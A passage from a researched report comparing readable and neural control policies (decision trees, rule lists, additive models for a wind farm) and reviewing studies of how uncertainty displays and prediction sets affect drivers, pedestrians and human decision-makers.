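where V(s) is the reward the teacher expects from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it expects if it first takes action a. With the delivery robot's costs, asking is the best action at a 40% chance of a person and costs 0.3, while driving on costs 39.6, so the weight is 39.3. At a 0.1% chance, the best and worst actions differ by only 0.9. The tree therefore has about 44 times as much reason to get the first case right.

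Weighting makes the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the video game Pong had 769 nodes and a perfect score, while a tree fitted without weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart needed only three nodes. However, the Pong teacher worked from screen images, and the tree received a few numbers such as the ball's position and speed. The tree therefore didn't have to extract these quantities from pixels, which is the hard part for a car.

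Software can also check a tree far more easily than a network. In a simplified Pong, a 31-node tree got the maximum score in tests, but a solver found that it could miss a ball starting near the edge of the screen. The network it was copied from did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. After one node was added at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

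### Measured gaps in simulated tasks

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten neural policies into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points that hold an action. These are some of the average rewards, where higher is better:

| Simulated task | Tree | Neural teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 488 | 500 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | −102 | −101 |
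| Swim | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft | 233 | 149 |
| Run on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walk on two legs (Walker2d) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees matched their teachers on the simpler tasks but earned only about half as much reward on running and walking. One tree beat its teacher at landing, but that teacher was probably poor, since a different network scored 262 on a version of the task with continuous controls.

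A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read, so these gaps understate how much performance a readable tree loses. Ringer and Tokic therefore removed branches step by step, re-running the policy to measure each cut's effect on the reward. On the continuous landing task, the full tree kept about 90% of the teacher's reward, a version with 126 leaves kept 62%, and one with 32 leaves, small enough to print on a page, kept 78%. The 32-leaf tree may have beaten the 126-leaf one by chance, because results varied widely between landings.

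The gap depends heavily on the tree's size and on the teacher. For the same running figure, Bastani and colleagues' tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, only 4% below its teacher's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored more than twice as high as Bastani and colleagues' teacher. Their tree scored 44% below their own teacher but still above Bastani and colleagues' teacher, though the versions of the task may differ.

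Part of a readable model's performance gap can come from the copying method. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees, which are trained to copy a teacher policy, do not achieve the best possible performance for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a copied tree performs poorly when no tree can imitate the teacher well. A tree trained directly on the task might find a strategy that suits trees better.

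*BASIL*, by Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), takes that approach. It starts from 200 random lists of if-then rules, keeps the ones that earn the most reward with the fewest conditions, and combines and alters them over many rounds. Its single rule for the pole is to push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its turning speed above −0.30, and otherwise push left. This scored 500, the same as a neural network. The rules scored higher than the network for the car in the valley (−88.7 against −108.2) and for a swinging two-part pendulum (−75.1 against −94.2).

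Those leads are partly due to weak baselines, since Ringer and Tokic's networks scored −101 and −84 on the same two tasks. But the rules are readable. Anyone who works through the five rules for the car can see that the last one never applies, because the first four cover every position. Those four mostly amount to "push in the direction the car is already moving".

Ordinary trees do badly when an action must vary smoothly. Each split tests one quantity, such as speed, so a tree needs many splits to approximate a slanted boundary between two actions. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each split test a weighted sum of several quantities, puts a short formula at each end point in place of a fixed action, and merges neighboring regions with similar formulas. For a car in a valley with continuous controls, two rules matched the neural policy. Across nine simulated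 tasks, the models performed as well as or better than ordinary trees and were usually much smaller. Some of the ordinary trees kept less than 75% of the neural policy's reward.

Counting the numbers in a model may make this method's models seem more readable than they are. "Speed above 2" is easier to understand than "0.7 times position minus 0.4 times speed above 0.1", though both are short. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate readability and left a study with human readers for future work.

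A language model can also write the readable policy. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write and revise Python programs for simulated steel rolling, which presses a hot slab thinner in repeated passes. The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. The researchers chose not to compare their programs with a neural policy, so the results show how well a readable program can perform but not how much performance is lost by requiring readability.

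The results also show that a readable program can fail in ways its readers overlook. The software audited 174 programs and proved key safety properties for all of them. Yet the best program stalled under unfamiliar conditions, because no property required the slab to keep getting thinner. It also exceeded force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 for the hand-written program. The proofs covered the program's commands but not the resulting forces.

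A reward score can miss other losses in performance. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, copied a smooth pendulum controller into a small decision tree. The tree kept the pendulum stable by switching rapidly between extreme commands. A delivery robot that drove this way might arrive on time but wear out its motors and spill the food it was carrying.

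### A worked figure from a wind farm

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance is lost by making a wind farm's control policy readable. A wind farm sells its power in advance and pays a penalty if it delivers too much when the grid needs less, or too little when the grid needs more. It can reduce these penalties by adjusting its output during each 15-minute period, but it learns the price only afterwards. The paper trains a neural policy on 18 months of data from the Belgian grid and an offshore wind farm, and tests it on the following six.

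They copied it into an additive model, which adds up separate curves:

action = constant + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each z is an input, such as the latest price estimate or the minute of the period, and each f is a curve or a heat map that a person can plot. The software explains an action by listing what each curve added or subtracted. The full model had five curves and ten heat maps. The researchers then removed or replaced the effects that a market expert could not justify, which left one curve and six heat maps.

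| Controller | Remaining cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | none |
| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree with at most 4 leaves | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree with at most 8 leaves | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model approved by experts | 0.58 | 82% |
| Full additive model | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural policy | 0.21 | 93% |

Using the readable model therefore lowered performance by 11 percentage points, or €0.37 per megawatt every 15 minutes. For this 370-megawatt farm, that comes to about €4.8 million a year if the six test months were typical. Bruninx and colleagues note that operators rarely run neural controllers because nobody can inspect them. An operator who used the readable model instead of the price threshold would gain about €11.5 million a year.

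Most of the loss came from the experts' changes. Moving from the network to the full additive model cost €0.15, and the experts' changes cost another €0.27. Giving profitable decisions more weight in training, much as VIPER does, recovered €0.05. One effect the experts rejected made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecast error, regardless of what the grid needed. That effect may have earned money in the test data, but nobody could have defended it to the grid operator.

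The additive copy accounted for only 57% of the variation in the neural policy's actions, yet it kept 88% of the savings. If the farm ran the neural policy and used the additive model to explain it, many of the explanations would be wrong, as Rudin warns, but the model's curves faithfully explain the decisions when the farm runs the additive model itself.

By reading the model, the researchers also noticed that it cut output unusually sharply when the price estimate was between −€150 and −€200. They found that the final price was indeed more likely to be negative in that range, perhaps because other companies had not yet reacted. All of these results come from recorded data and a simulated market, and the controller has not run on the wind farm itself.

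### What happens to uncertainty in the copy

Distillation usually copies the teacher's actions but not its uncertainty. Suppose one leaf of a tree covers 100 of the delivery robot's past decisions, in which the neural policy asked for help 60 times and stopped 40 times. Ringer and Tokic's trees keep only the majority action, so the leaf would read "ask".

Keeping the 60–40 ratio would help less than it seems, because it could arise in two ways. The neural policy may have rated the two actions nearly equal each time. Or it may have strongly favored one action every time, asking when the helper was free and stopping when the helper was busy, while the tree had no branch for the helper's availability. In that case, the ratio reflects the tree's coarseness, not uncertainty about the shape.

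When actions are continuous, the copy can choose an action that the original policy avoids. Bruninx and colleagues' neural policy outputs a distribution over power settings, but they fit the copy to single actions by squared error, which pulls it toward the average. If a robot's policy passes a parked bicycle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, the average action is to drive straight into it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues copy only policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, and suggest adding a spread to each rule as a next step.

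*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) keeps more of the teacher's behavior. Its copy is a linear formula that outputs a probability for every action, and training penalizes differences from the teacher's probabilities. The copy came close to the teacher on a pendulum, a car in a valley and a trading task. But a 60% chance of asking for help doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the shape is a person. The spread in the wind-farm policy's actions is even harder to interpret, because training rewards varied actions to keep the policy exploring.

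None of these studies tested whether a copy's uncertainty estimates were calibrated. A single tree also has no equivalent of disagreement between networks, so it would assign a person in a mascot costume to some leaf and return that leaf's action as if the case were ordinary.

A better design would give the decision tree the uncertainty estimate as an input. The delivery robot's thresholds for asking and stopping would form a tree with three leaves, and the log would record the estimate. But a perception network would still produce the estimate, so someone would have to check its calibration and use an attribution method to find out that the van caused the uncertainty.

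Readable rules can also determine when a system gathers more information. *Information Templates* (2025) describes a policy that chooses which piece of information to acquire next by weighing its cost against how much it would improve the decision. In one test, five short groups of rules covered 99.9% of cases. The policy earned more reward than two other readable methods with trees of similar size.

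### Readable checks on a neural planner

A company can keep a neural planner and add a readable layer that lets most actions through and replaces those that break a rule. The shield that Mazzi and colleagues built for a simulation-based planner worked this way without lowering the reward. An extra node does the same job within Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used readable rules to find weaknesses in neural policies. A robot that swims well to the left should swim equally well to the right, so they took a rule copied from the network, mirrored it, and let it override the network in the mirrored situation. On the simulated swimmer, 61% of the mirrored rules improved the reward, by at most 4.2%. On the running figure, 14% improved it, by at most 2.9%, and on a simulated arm reaching for a target, none did. The best of up to 200 attempts will look good partly by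 luck, but a 61% success rate suggests a real weakness in the network.

These combinations may reduce performance only slightly, but they explain only some of the decisions. The rule explains the decision when it overrides the planner, but when it allows the planner's action, the log can show only that the action was allowed, and the reason for choosing it remains inside the network. The rule also depends on its inputs. If the perception system estimates a 0% chance that a person is present, a rule that slows the robot when that chance is above 0.3% will not trigger.

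### Driving and manipulation

The measured gaps between readable and neural policies all come from simulated tasks or recorded data. The most complex task, the running figure, has 17 inputs and six outputs. The closest task to manipulation is the simulated reaching arm, which doesn't grasp objects or use a camera. The only comparison from working robots is Serve Robotics' own, between its learned model and its older hand-written logic. The learned model did better, which suggests that the gap can be large on a real pavement, but a better readable program than the old logic may have been possible.

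Ling and colleagues tested something different for driving. Their model looks at a single photograph of a street, picks out the important objects, and outputs actions (forward, stop, left, right) together with reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green". They changed it so that it outputs evidence for and against each action and reason. The model's uncertainty about each one is then

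uncertainty = 2 / (evidence for + evidence against + 2)

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 100%. With three units of evidence for stopping and none against, it is 2/5, or 40%. Further training then gave more weight to pictures the model got wrong or was unsure about because it had not learned enough, and less to pictures that were inherently ambiguous.

The F1 score rose from 0.665 to 0.727 for actions and from 0.452 to 0.603 for reasons. Most of both gains came from the new form of output, before the extra training. The model found more of the correct reasons (67% instead of 41%), but a smaller share of the reasons it gave were correct (61% instead of 71%). A passenger would hear more reasons, and about four in ten would be wrong. The figures for actions also call for caution, because the published precision of 26.9% is incompatible with an F1 score of 0.727 if both are averages of the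 same kind.

This result shows that accuracy and explanation can improve together, which counts against a strict trade-off. It does not show how much performance a readable model gives up, because this model is still a large neural network that outputs reasons next to its actions, and those reasons may have no effect on what it does. Ling and colleagues did not report whether the uncertainty was calibrated. They consider the model unready for vehicles and say it handles ambiguous pictures badly. This may be partly because training gave such pictures, including the dark shape behind the van, less weight.

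### When the trade-off appears

Readable models lose no performance on tasks with a few named inputs and a simple strategy, such as balancing a pole. The loss is small when they can use smooth formulas and be focused on the decisions that matter, as on the wind farm, though experts' demands for justification then increased it. The loss is large when a short decision tree has to control a body with many joints that needs finely varied movements. For raw camera and lidar data, nobody has yet written a short set of rules to compare with a network.

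A delivery robot combines both situations. It needs a neural network for perception, but its decision to go on, stop or ask for help depends on a few numbers, such as the chance that a person is present and how much of the helper's time a request would take. A readable model is likely to lose little performance on that decision, provided that the perception network passes on its probabilities.

Rudin proposes requiring organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. For robots, the report would also have to state the interpretable model's size, because a tree with 9,757 nodes can perform nearly as well as an opaque model but is too large for anyone to read.

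## Showing uncertainty to drivers, passengers and pedestrians

A driver who has to take over from an automated car has no time to read even a short decision tree. A conditionally automated car, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 3, drives itself. The driver may watch a film but must take control when the car signals. In one experiment, the signal came seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 220 meters in that time.

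Many designers want to show drivers how uncertain the car is before anything goes wrong. Researchers can test these displays by measuring what people do, such as where they look and how close they come to a crash, or by asking them how much they trust the car. A high trust rating does not mean a display works, because a driver who trusts a car that is about to fail is in more danger than one who doubts it.

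### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which the dashboard showed a drawing of an uncertain face in unclear situations. Participants worked on other tasks while the car drove. When the automation failed, participants who were shown the face kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before an impact if nothing changes, than those who were not. They also trusted the system more.

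In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers, some of whom saw a row of seven bars showing how well the car could cope. According to Alexander Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road than the others but took over faster. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), which compares the two experiments, notes that the drivers with the bars also trusted the automation less.

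Both displays improved takeovers, but trust rose with the face and fell with the bars. The face may have raised trust simply because it looked human. Bars are more abstract and may hide where the uncertainty comes from. Trust ratings alone would have been a poor guide to which display helped.

Kunze and colleagues wanted to show several levels of uncertainty in a form that drivers would grasp intuitively. Their dashboard showed an animated heartbeat and its rate, which ranged from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second when the rate rose. Half of the 34 participants had this display. All of them spent 20 minutes in a simulated car on a motorway, searching for targets on a tablet while the fog changed. The car then prompted them to take over, with a stopped vehicle ahead and another car passing on the right.

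| Measure | No display | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Correct answers about the traffic | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Rated effort (1–7) | 3.71 | 5.53 |

At 70 miles per hour, the two minimum times correspond to gaps of about 51 and 87 meters. First reactions did not differ significantly, so the larger margin probably came from what drivers did next. A driver who already knew about the passing car could choose a way around the stopped one without swerving. Halfway through the drive, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked each person four questions about what was around the car, and the answers support this explanation.

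Each group had only 17 people, who each took over once, so a few very late drivers could account for much of the gap in time to collision. The test on the answers also treats each group's 68 answers as independent, although each person gave four.

### How a display could make a takeover safer

Kunze and colleagues explain the benefit through trust. Their model runs roughly as follows:

1. The display changes how much the driver trusts the car at that moment.
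2. Trust comes closer to what the car can actually do.
3. When trust falls, the driver looks at the road more and at the other task less.
4. The driver knows what the surrounding traffic is doing.
5. If the car asks for help, the driver can choose a safe maneuver.

The heartbeat experiment provides some evidence for most of these steps. In the researchers' fitted model, trust fell by about 48 percentage points between the clearest air and the thickest fog among drivers with the display, and by about two points among those without it. Drivers with the display also reduced the share of their time spent on the search task by 22 percentage points in the last 40 seconds, when the fog was thickest, compared with the 40 seconds before. Drivers without it hardly changed where they looked. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, likewise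 found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less.

Both groups could see the fog through the windshield, so the display gave drivers little new information. Its main effect was to make them act on what they saw.

It is less clear that trust made them act. The red flash could have drawn their eyes to the dashboard and then to the road, whatever they thought of the car. Drivers who checked the road and instruments more often did report lower trust, but that correlation doesn't show which came first. Helldin and colleagues' result also fits the model poorly, since their drivers trusted the car less and still looked away for longer. Perhaps they could see from the bars when looking away was safe. A better understanding of the car might affect drivers' behaviour in the way trust is thought to. Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly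 automated vehicles*, a simulator study with 50 people, reports that uncertainty information gave drivers a more accurate idea of how the system worked than conventional alarms did.

Step 2 has the weakest support. Kunze and colleagues distinguish the calibration of trust from its resolution, which is how finely trust varies with the car's ability. The heartbeat clearly improved resolution. They could not measure calibration, because the car had no true failure rate for each density of fog, only a single scripted failure. A driver who reported 50% trust in thick fog may therefore have trusted the car too much, too little or the right amount.

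### The cost of watching a display

Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. They also solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even when the heart rate was at its lowest, because they kept checking whether it had changed. Of the six workload ratings, only effort was significantly higher, but participants particularly disliked the constant checking. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep it up for long in a car that drives safely.

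One remedy is a display that people notice without looking directly at it. Kunze and colleagues also tried a light strip and a vibrating seat, and a main aim of Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), is to design less demanding displays. More detailed displays are more demanding. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers saw a separate uncertainty for each of the car's functions. Less experienced drivers benefited most at takeover, and interviews suggested that the extra workload limited the benefits.

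Drivers with something entertaining to watch may ignore a display altogether. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, projected short documentaries onto the view ahead during a 14-minute simulated drive and tracked where people looked. They divided 215 participants into four groups. One group had only the videos. Another also had bars beside the picture, which grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. In a third group, high uncertainty replaced the picture with the words "check environment", while the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions. These are the average times that people spent looking at the video area:

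| Group | Whole drive | Only while the video was playing in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

People with the bars looked at the video for 39 seconds longer than people without them. Chance could easily produce a difference this size, so the experiment doesn't establish that the bars made drivers less attentive. It does suggest that the bars failed in their purpose of making drivers more attentive. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars left drivers to decide whether to stop watching, and that people absorbed in a video decide this badly.

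Interruptions cut viewing time by about a fifth, and the right-hand column shows that the effect lasted after the picture came back. People kept glancing at the road in a regular rhythm for some time afterwards. Gerber and colleagues also think that bars help by warning that an interruption is coming. They base this mainly on their own viewing of the gaze recordings, since the 22-second difference between the last two groups was not significant.

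Interrupting people did surprisingly little harm. The four groups gave the system nearly identical usability scores and remembered about as much of the documentaries. However, Gerber and colleagues did not test a takeover. They also asked participants to click whenever they noticed certain roadside signs, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many they noticed or how fast. This is weak evidence, because the signs were there to give people a reason to watch the road, but it leaves open whether the extra looking led anyone to see more. Some people may also have watched the traffic through the videos, which were transparent.

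### Warning the driver earlier

A car can also wait to alert the driver until a takeover becomes likely. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) tested an alert that came before the takeover request. Sixty people took part online, in scenarios with varying traffic and distracting tasks.

With the early alert, participants gave higher ratings for how much notice they had, how prepared they felt and how effective the alerts were. They also understood better why the car wanted them to take over. The alert made switching away from a very distracting task only slightly easier, and it was still hard. People who feel prepared at a computer may still steer badly, so these ratings cannot replace measurements of time to collision.

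Early alerts suit predictable handovers. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a three-stage request (information, warning, command) for a car approaching its freeway exit. That handover is predictable minutes ahead, but one caused by a stopped vehicle in fog may not be.

Drivers also take over when the car hasn't asked, because they think it has missed something. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that showing drivers what the car perceives in complex city traffic made them switch off the automation less often, without slowing their response to a takeover request. This could be an improvement if most of those interventions were unnecessary, but it could also lead to accidents that drivers would have prevented by taking over.

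### What passengers make of it

In a car that never needs a driver, a passenger who sees that the car is uncertain can do little except worry or ask it to stop. Most studies of passengers therefore collect ratings from them.

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched six eight-minute videos of city driving over three days. Software colored vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and road signs yellow. An icon above each pedestrian showed whether the software expected that person to cross. The display contained no separate measure of uncertainty, but viewers could see the software's limits from its mistakes, such as misplaced colors and icons that kept changing.

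Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people also felt safer. Their ratings of their own awareness of the situation did not change. Everyone saw the colors and icons, so the rise in trust may have come from six rides without an incident rather than from the graphics. The researchers added the graphics to finished recordings, so the software's mistakes could not affect the driving. Viewers might see the software miss several people at a bus stop, watch the car drive on safely, and wrongly conclude that such mistakes are harmless.

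Twenty-five participants, half of the total, wrote comments, and ten of them complained about wrong or unreliable graphics. One pointed out that the software had labeled a statue as a person. Another could not tell whether a pedestrian was about to cross, because the icon changed too often. The flickering reflected instability in the software's predictions, but a steady sign for "unsure" would have been easier to use.

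In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) drew vehicles' predicted paths on the road. In their first online study, 280 people watched a simulated ride with one of 12 designs or with none. The designs combined a line, a double line or a cone with color and transparency. None of them differed significantly from the plain video in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. The colors always ran from blue near the vehicle to red farther ahead, so they showed that the distant future is uncertain, which viewers probably knew, but could not show which of the other cars was hard to predict.

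The second study used a recording of a real drive and 238 new participants. Each participant saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both, or neither. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 with the car's own path and 3.41 without it. Colley and colleagues write in their summary that showing the other vehicles' paths improved perceived safety, but the difference was not significant in their tests.

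People who saw the other vehicles' paths also rated the car's steering, braking and acceleration higher than people who saw no paths did, by 0.7 to 1 point out of 7, although both groups had watched the same drive. A person had driven the car, and the software calculated its "planned path" afterwards. The display therefore improved people's opinion of the same driving and raised their trust by showing a plan that had not controlled the car. Colley and colleagues consider the difference between the human's path and the software's minor. Even so, the result suggests that higher trust does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

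### A percentage on the front of the car

Unlike passengers, pedestrians mainly want to know whether the car will stop. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, put 26 people in a virtual street at night, where a driverless car approached from the right. In every trial, the car projected a green crosswalk onto the road to show that it was giving way. In half the trials, a screen on the front of the car also read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other half, the car showed uncertainty by slowing, speeding up again and then stopping, more abruptly when its confidence was low.

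Participants found the percentage easier to notice and understand than the uneven movement, and they felt safer with it and trusted the car more. But the car always braked smoothly when it showed a percentage, so participants may have been rating the braking. Some of them thought the uneven movement was a fault. No trial had smooth braking and a green crosswalk without a percentage, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding the percentage helps at all.

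Without an explanation beforehand, seven people took the number to be the car's confidence or certainty, six its accuracy in detecting them, and four its battery level. Those who read it correctly still had to decide what to do. One would have crossed at 90% and waited at 20%, while another felt unsafe at 95%. At 20%, the car also sent conflicting messages, because the green crosswalk meant people could cross, but the low number suggested that the car might not have recognized them. A cautious designer would make the car stop and show no crosswalk until it was sure.

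The car stopped every time, and Luo and colleagues collected only ratings and interviews, so their study did not measure how many people would have stepped in front of a car that showed 20% and then failed to stop.

The stakes are lower for delivery robots on pavements. Luo and colleagues cite two online studies by Cumbal and colleagues, in which showing a delivery robot's confidence made it seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. They also cite work by Yu and colleagues on robots that show uncertainty so that passers-by will offer help. For the robot behind the van, prompting help might be more useful than showing a percentage, because a passer-by could look past the van and tell the robot what was there.

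### What a person can do in a few seconds

A driver in fog has no time for a list of possible objects, or to work out what "probably clear" means. The formats tested so far differ in how much a person can take from one glance:

| Format | What a glance tells a person | What the person can do | Measured behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain face | Something is wrong | Look at the road | Longer time to collision |
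| Seven bars | How well the car can cope | Decide how long to look away | Faster takeover, more time looking away |
| Heartbeat with number | How uncertain the car is, for those who know the scale | Look at the road more as it rises | Larger margin, gentler steering |
| Interrupted video | Time to look up | Look at the road | Less time on the video |
| Colored road users | Whom the car has missed | Watch that person | None |
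| Planned path | Where the car will go | Object, or prepare to take over | None |
| Percentage on the car | Perhaps how sure the car is | Wait or cross | None |

The formats that people can act on fastest contain the least information. An interrupted video needs no interpretation, but a driver who looks up still has to search the whole scene. Bars and percentages show how much uncertainty there is but not where. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which both formats lowered trust and slowed responses compared with no display.

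Coloring road users and planned paths does show where the problem is. It might help most after something else has made the driver look up. For instance, a video the driver is watching could stop, and the windshield could then mark the patch of road that the car cannot see. None of the experiments above tested that combination.

### Failures without a warning

The displayed heart rate was at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the takeover request, so the display correctly signalled high uncertainty before the only failure in the experiment. Kunze and colleagues did not test a failure at a low heart rate. Real systems can fail while they are confident, as one did when it misclassified the side of a trailer as bright sky. In such a failure, a driver who had learned to look away when the display showed 50 beats per minute might be worse off than a driver with no display.

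A fixed formula set the heart rate from visibility, and the bars beside the videos followed the ratings of 18 experts, who turned a mouse wheel as the drive they were watching became more or less difficult. Neither display used an estimate from driving software. A display in a real car would have to rely on a model's own estimates, which can be as badly calibrated as OpenVLA's were on long tasks.

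Failures are also far more frequent in a simulator, at one in 20 minutes, than a driver would meet on the road. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had also told participants about possible failures and had them practice emergency maneuvers. Suppose a real car shows high uncertainty for one minute in every hour and needs help once in 1,000 hours. Even if every failure falls within one of those minutes, the driver will sit through about 1,000 minutes of high uncertainty for each emergency. Many drivers would stop looking up long before then. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for long periods began to miss changes in it.

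To find out whether drivers keep responding to a display, researchers would have to leave it in people's cars for months and record where they look when it changes. They could use a simulator to safely test failures that happen while the display shows low uncertainty. They would script a failure at 50 beats per minute and compare drivers who have the display with drivers who don't.

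## Probabilities, prediction sets and words for people who make the decision

A remote operator, a rescue coordinator or a clinician working with a robot usually has more time than a driver in fog. They can compare options, ask for another picture and consider the consequences of a mistake. A system can therefore give them more information about its uncertainty, but its designers still have to choose whether to present it as probabilities, prediction sets or words.

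For the dark shape behind the van, with a 40% chance of a person, the operator's screen could show any of these:

| Format | What the operator sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a percentage | "Boxes, 60%" | That the other 40% is a person |
| Prediction set | "Person or boxes. Lists like this contain the right answer 90% of the time." | Which is likelier |
| Frequency display | ●●●●○○○○○○ "Of 10 shapes like this, 4 were people." | How many past cases the figure comes from |
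| Verbal phrase | "There may well be a person." | How likely "may well" is |

"Boxes, 60%" leaves out the person, who is the reason the robot called. The prediction set includes the person, but with the 35% cut-off from the earlier example, it would be the same whether the chance of a person was 36% or 64%. The dots show the whole estimate, if the robot's figures are calibrated.

### Lists that grow with doubt

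Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from a list whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. They registered their main analysis in advance and gave each of 450 paid participants one of three tasks:

- name an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 possible answers)
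- choose the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment (10 possible answers)
- decide what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to (10 possible answers)

In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers set the cut-off so that both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often. Participants could also choose an answer not on the list.

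| Task | Average length of conformal set | Effect compared with three fixed answers (d) | Effect compared with no help (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical spread in accuracy among people. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen person with a conformal set would score higher than a randomly chosen person with a fixed list about 64% of the time. The effect was smallest on the emotion task, where accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The advantage over fixed lists was statistically significant in all three tasks.

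Conformal sets did not clearly slow people down in the trial. People given these sets were fastest on objects and names, though only the difference on names was significant. People without help were fastest on emotions, but the difference could be due to chance.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A fixed list shows two wrong alternatives even when the model's confidence is high. In a follow-up with 50 new people, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient version of the method, which lengthened the emotion lists from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had only one answer. For the delivery robot, this supports showing "boxes" alone when the picture is clear and adding "person" when it isn't.

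Neither group saw probabilities, so the trial can't show whether a list works better than a percentage. People with lists did worse than the model alone on two of the tasks. On the emotion task, the model's best guess was right 67.2% of the time, eight points above the accuracy of people with conformal sets. On objects that the model recognized badly, such as bandages and buckets, people tended to do worse with its lists than without them.

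### Lists compared with percentages

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues come closer to comparing the two formats in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help. The others saw the model's best guess with a percentage, its ten best guesses with percentages, or a conformal set without percentages. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the single best guess, 64% with the ten best guesses and 66% with the conformal set.

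The similar averages hide large differences. The researchers had altered 12 of each person's 16 images with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which made many of the model's percentages unreliable. These are the estimated accuracies on the altered images:

| Altered images | No help | Best guess with percentage | Ten guesses with percentages | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | not given | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
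| Hard, shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Percentages worked better where the model's confidence was sound. On hard images, people were less accurate with a single confident guess than with no help. Conformal sets avoided that harm, but with 91 labels, people did no better using them than working without help.

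People can choose the wrong answer even when their prediction set contains the right one. On unaltered images, when people with conformal sets answered wrongly, the right label was in their set 60% of the time.

The sets mostly achieved their stated coverage on the altered images. *conformal prediction and people* (2024), a blog post about the study, says that the study would ideally have included cases where the stated coverage was false. Such cases could be dangerous. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose from conformal sets 92% to 99% of the time, very close to the stated coverage, so they would probably have trusted a false figure just as closely.

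Calibration matters for percentages too. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system. They report that well-calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy by 20%.

### Choosing the best worst case

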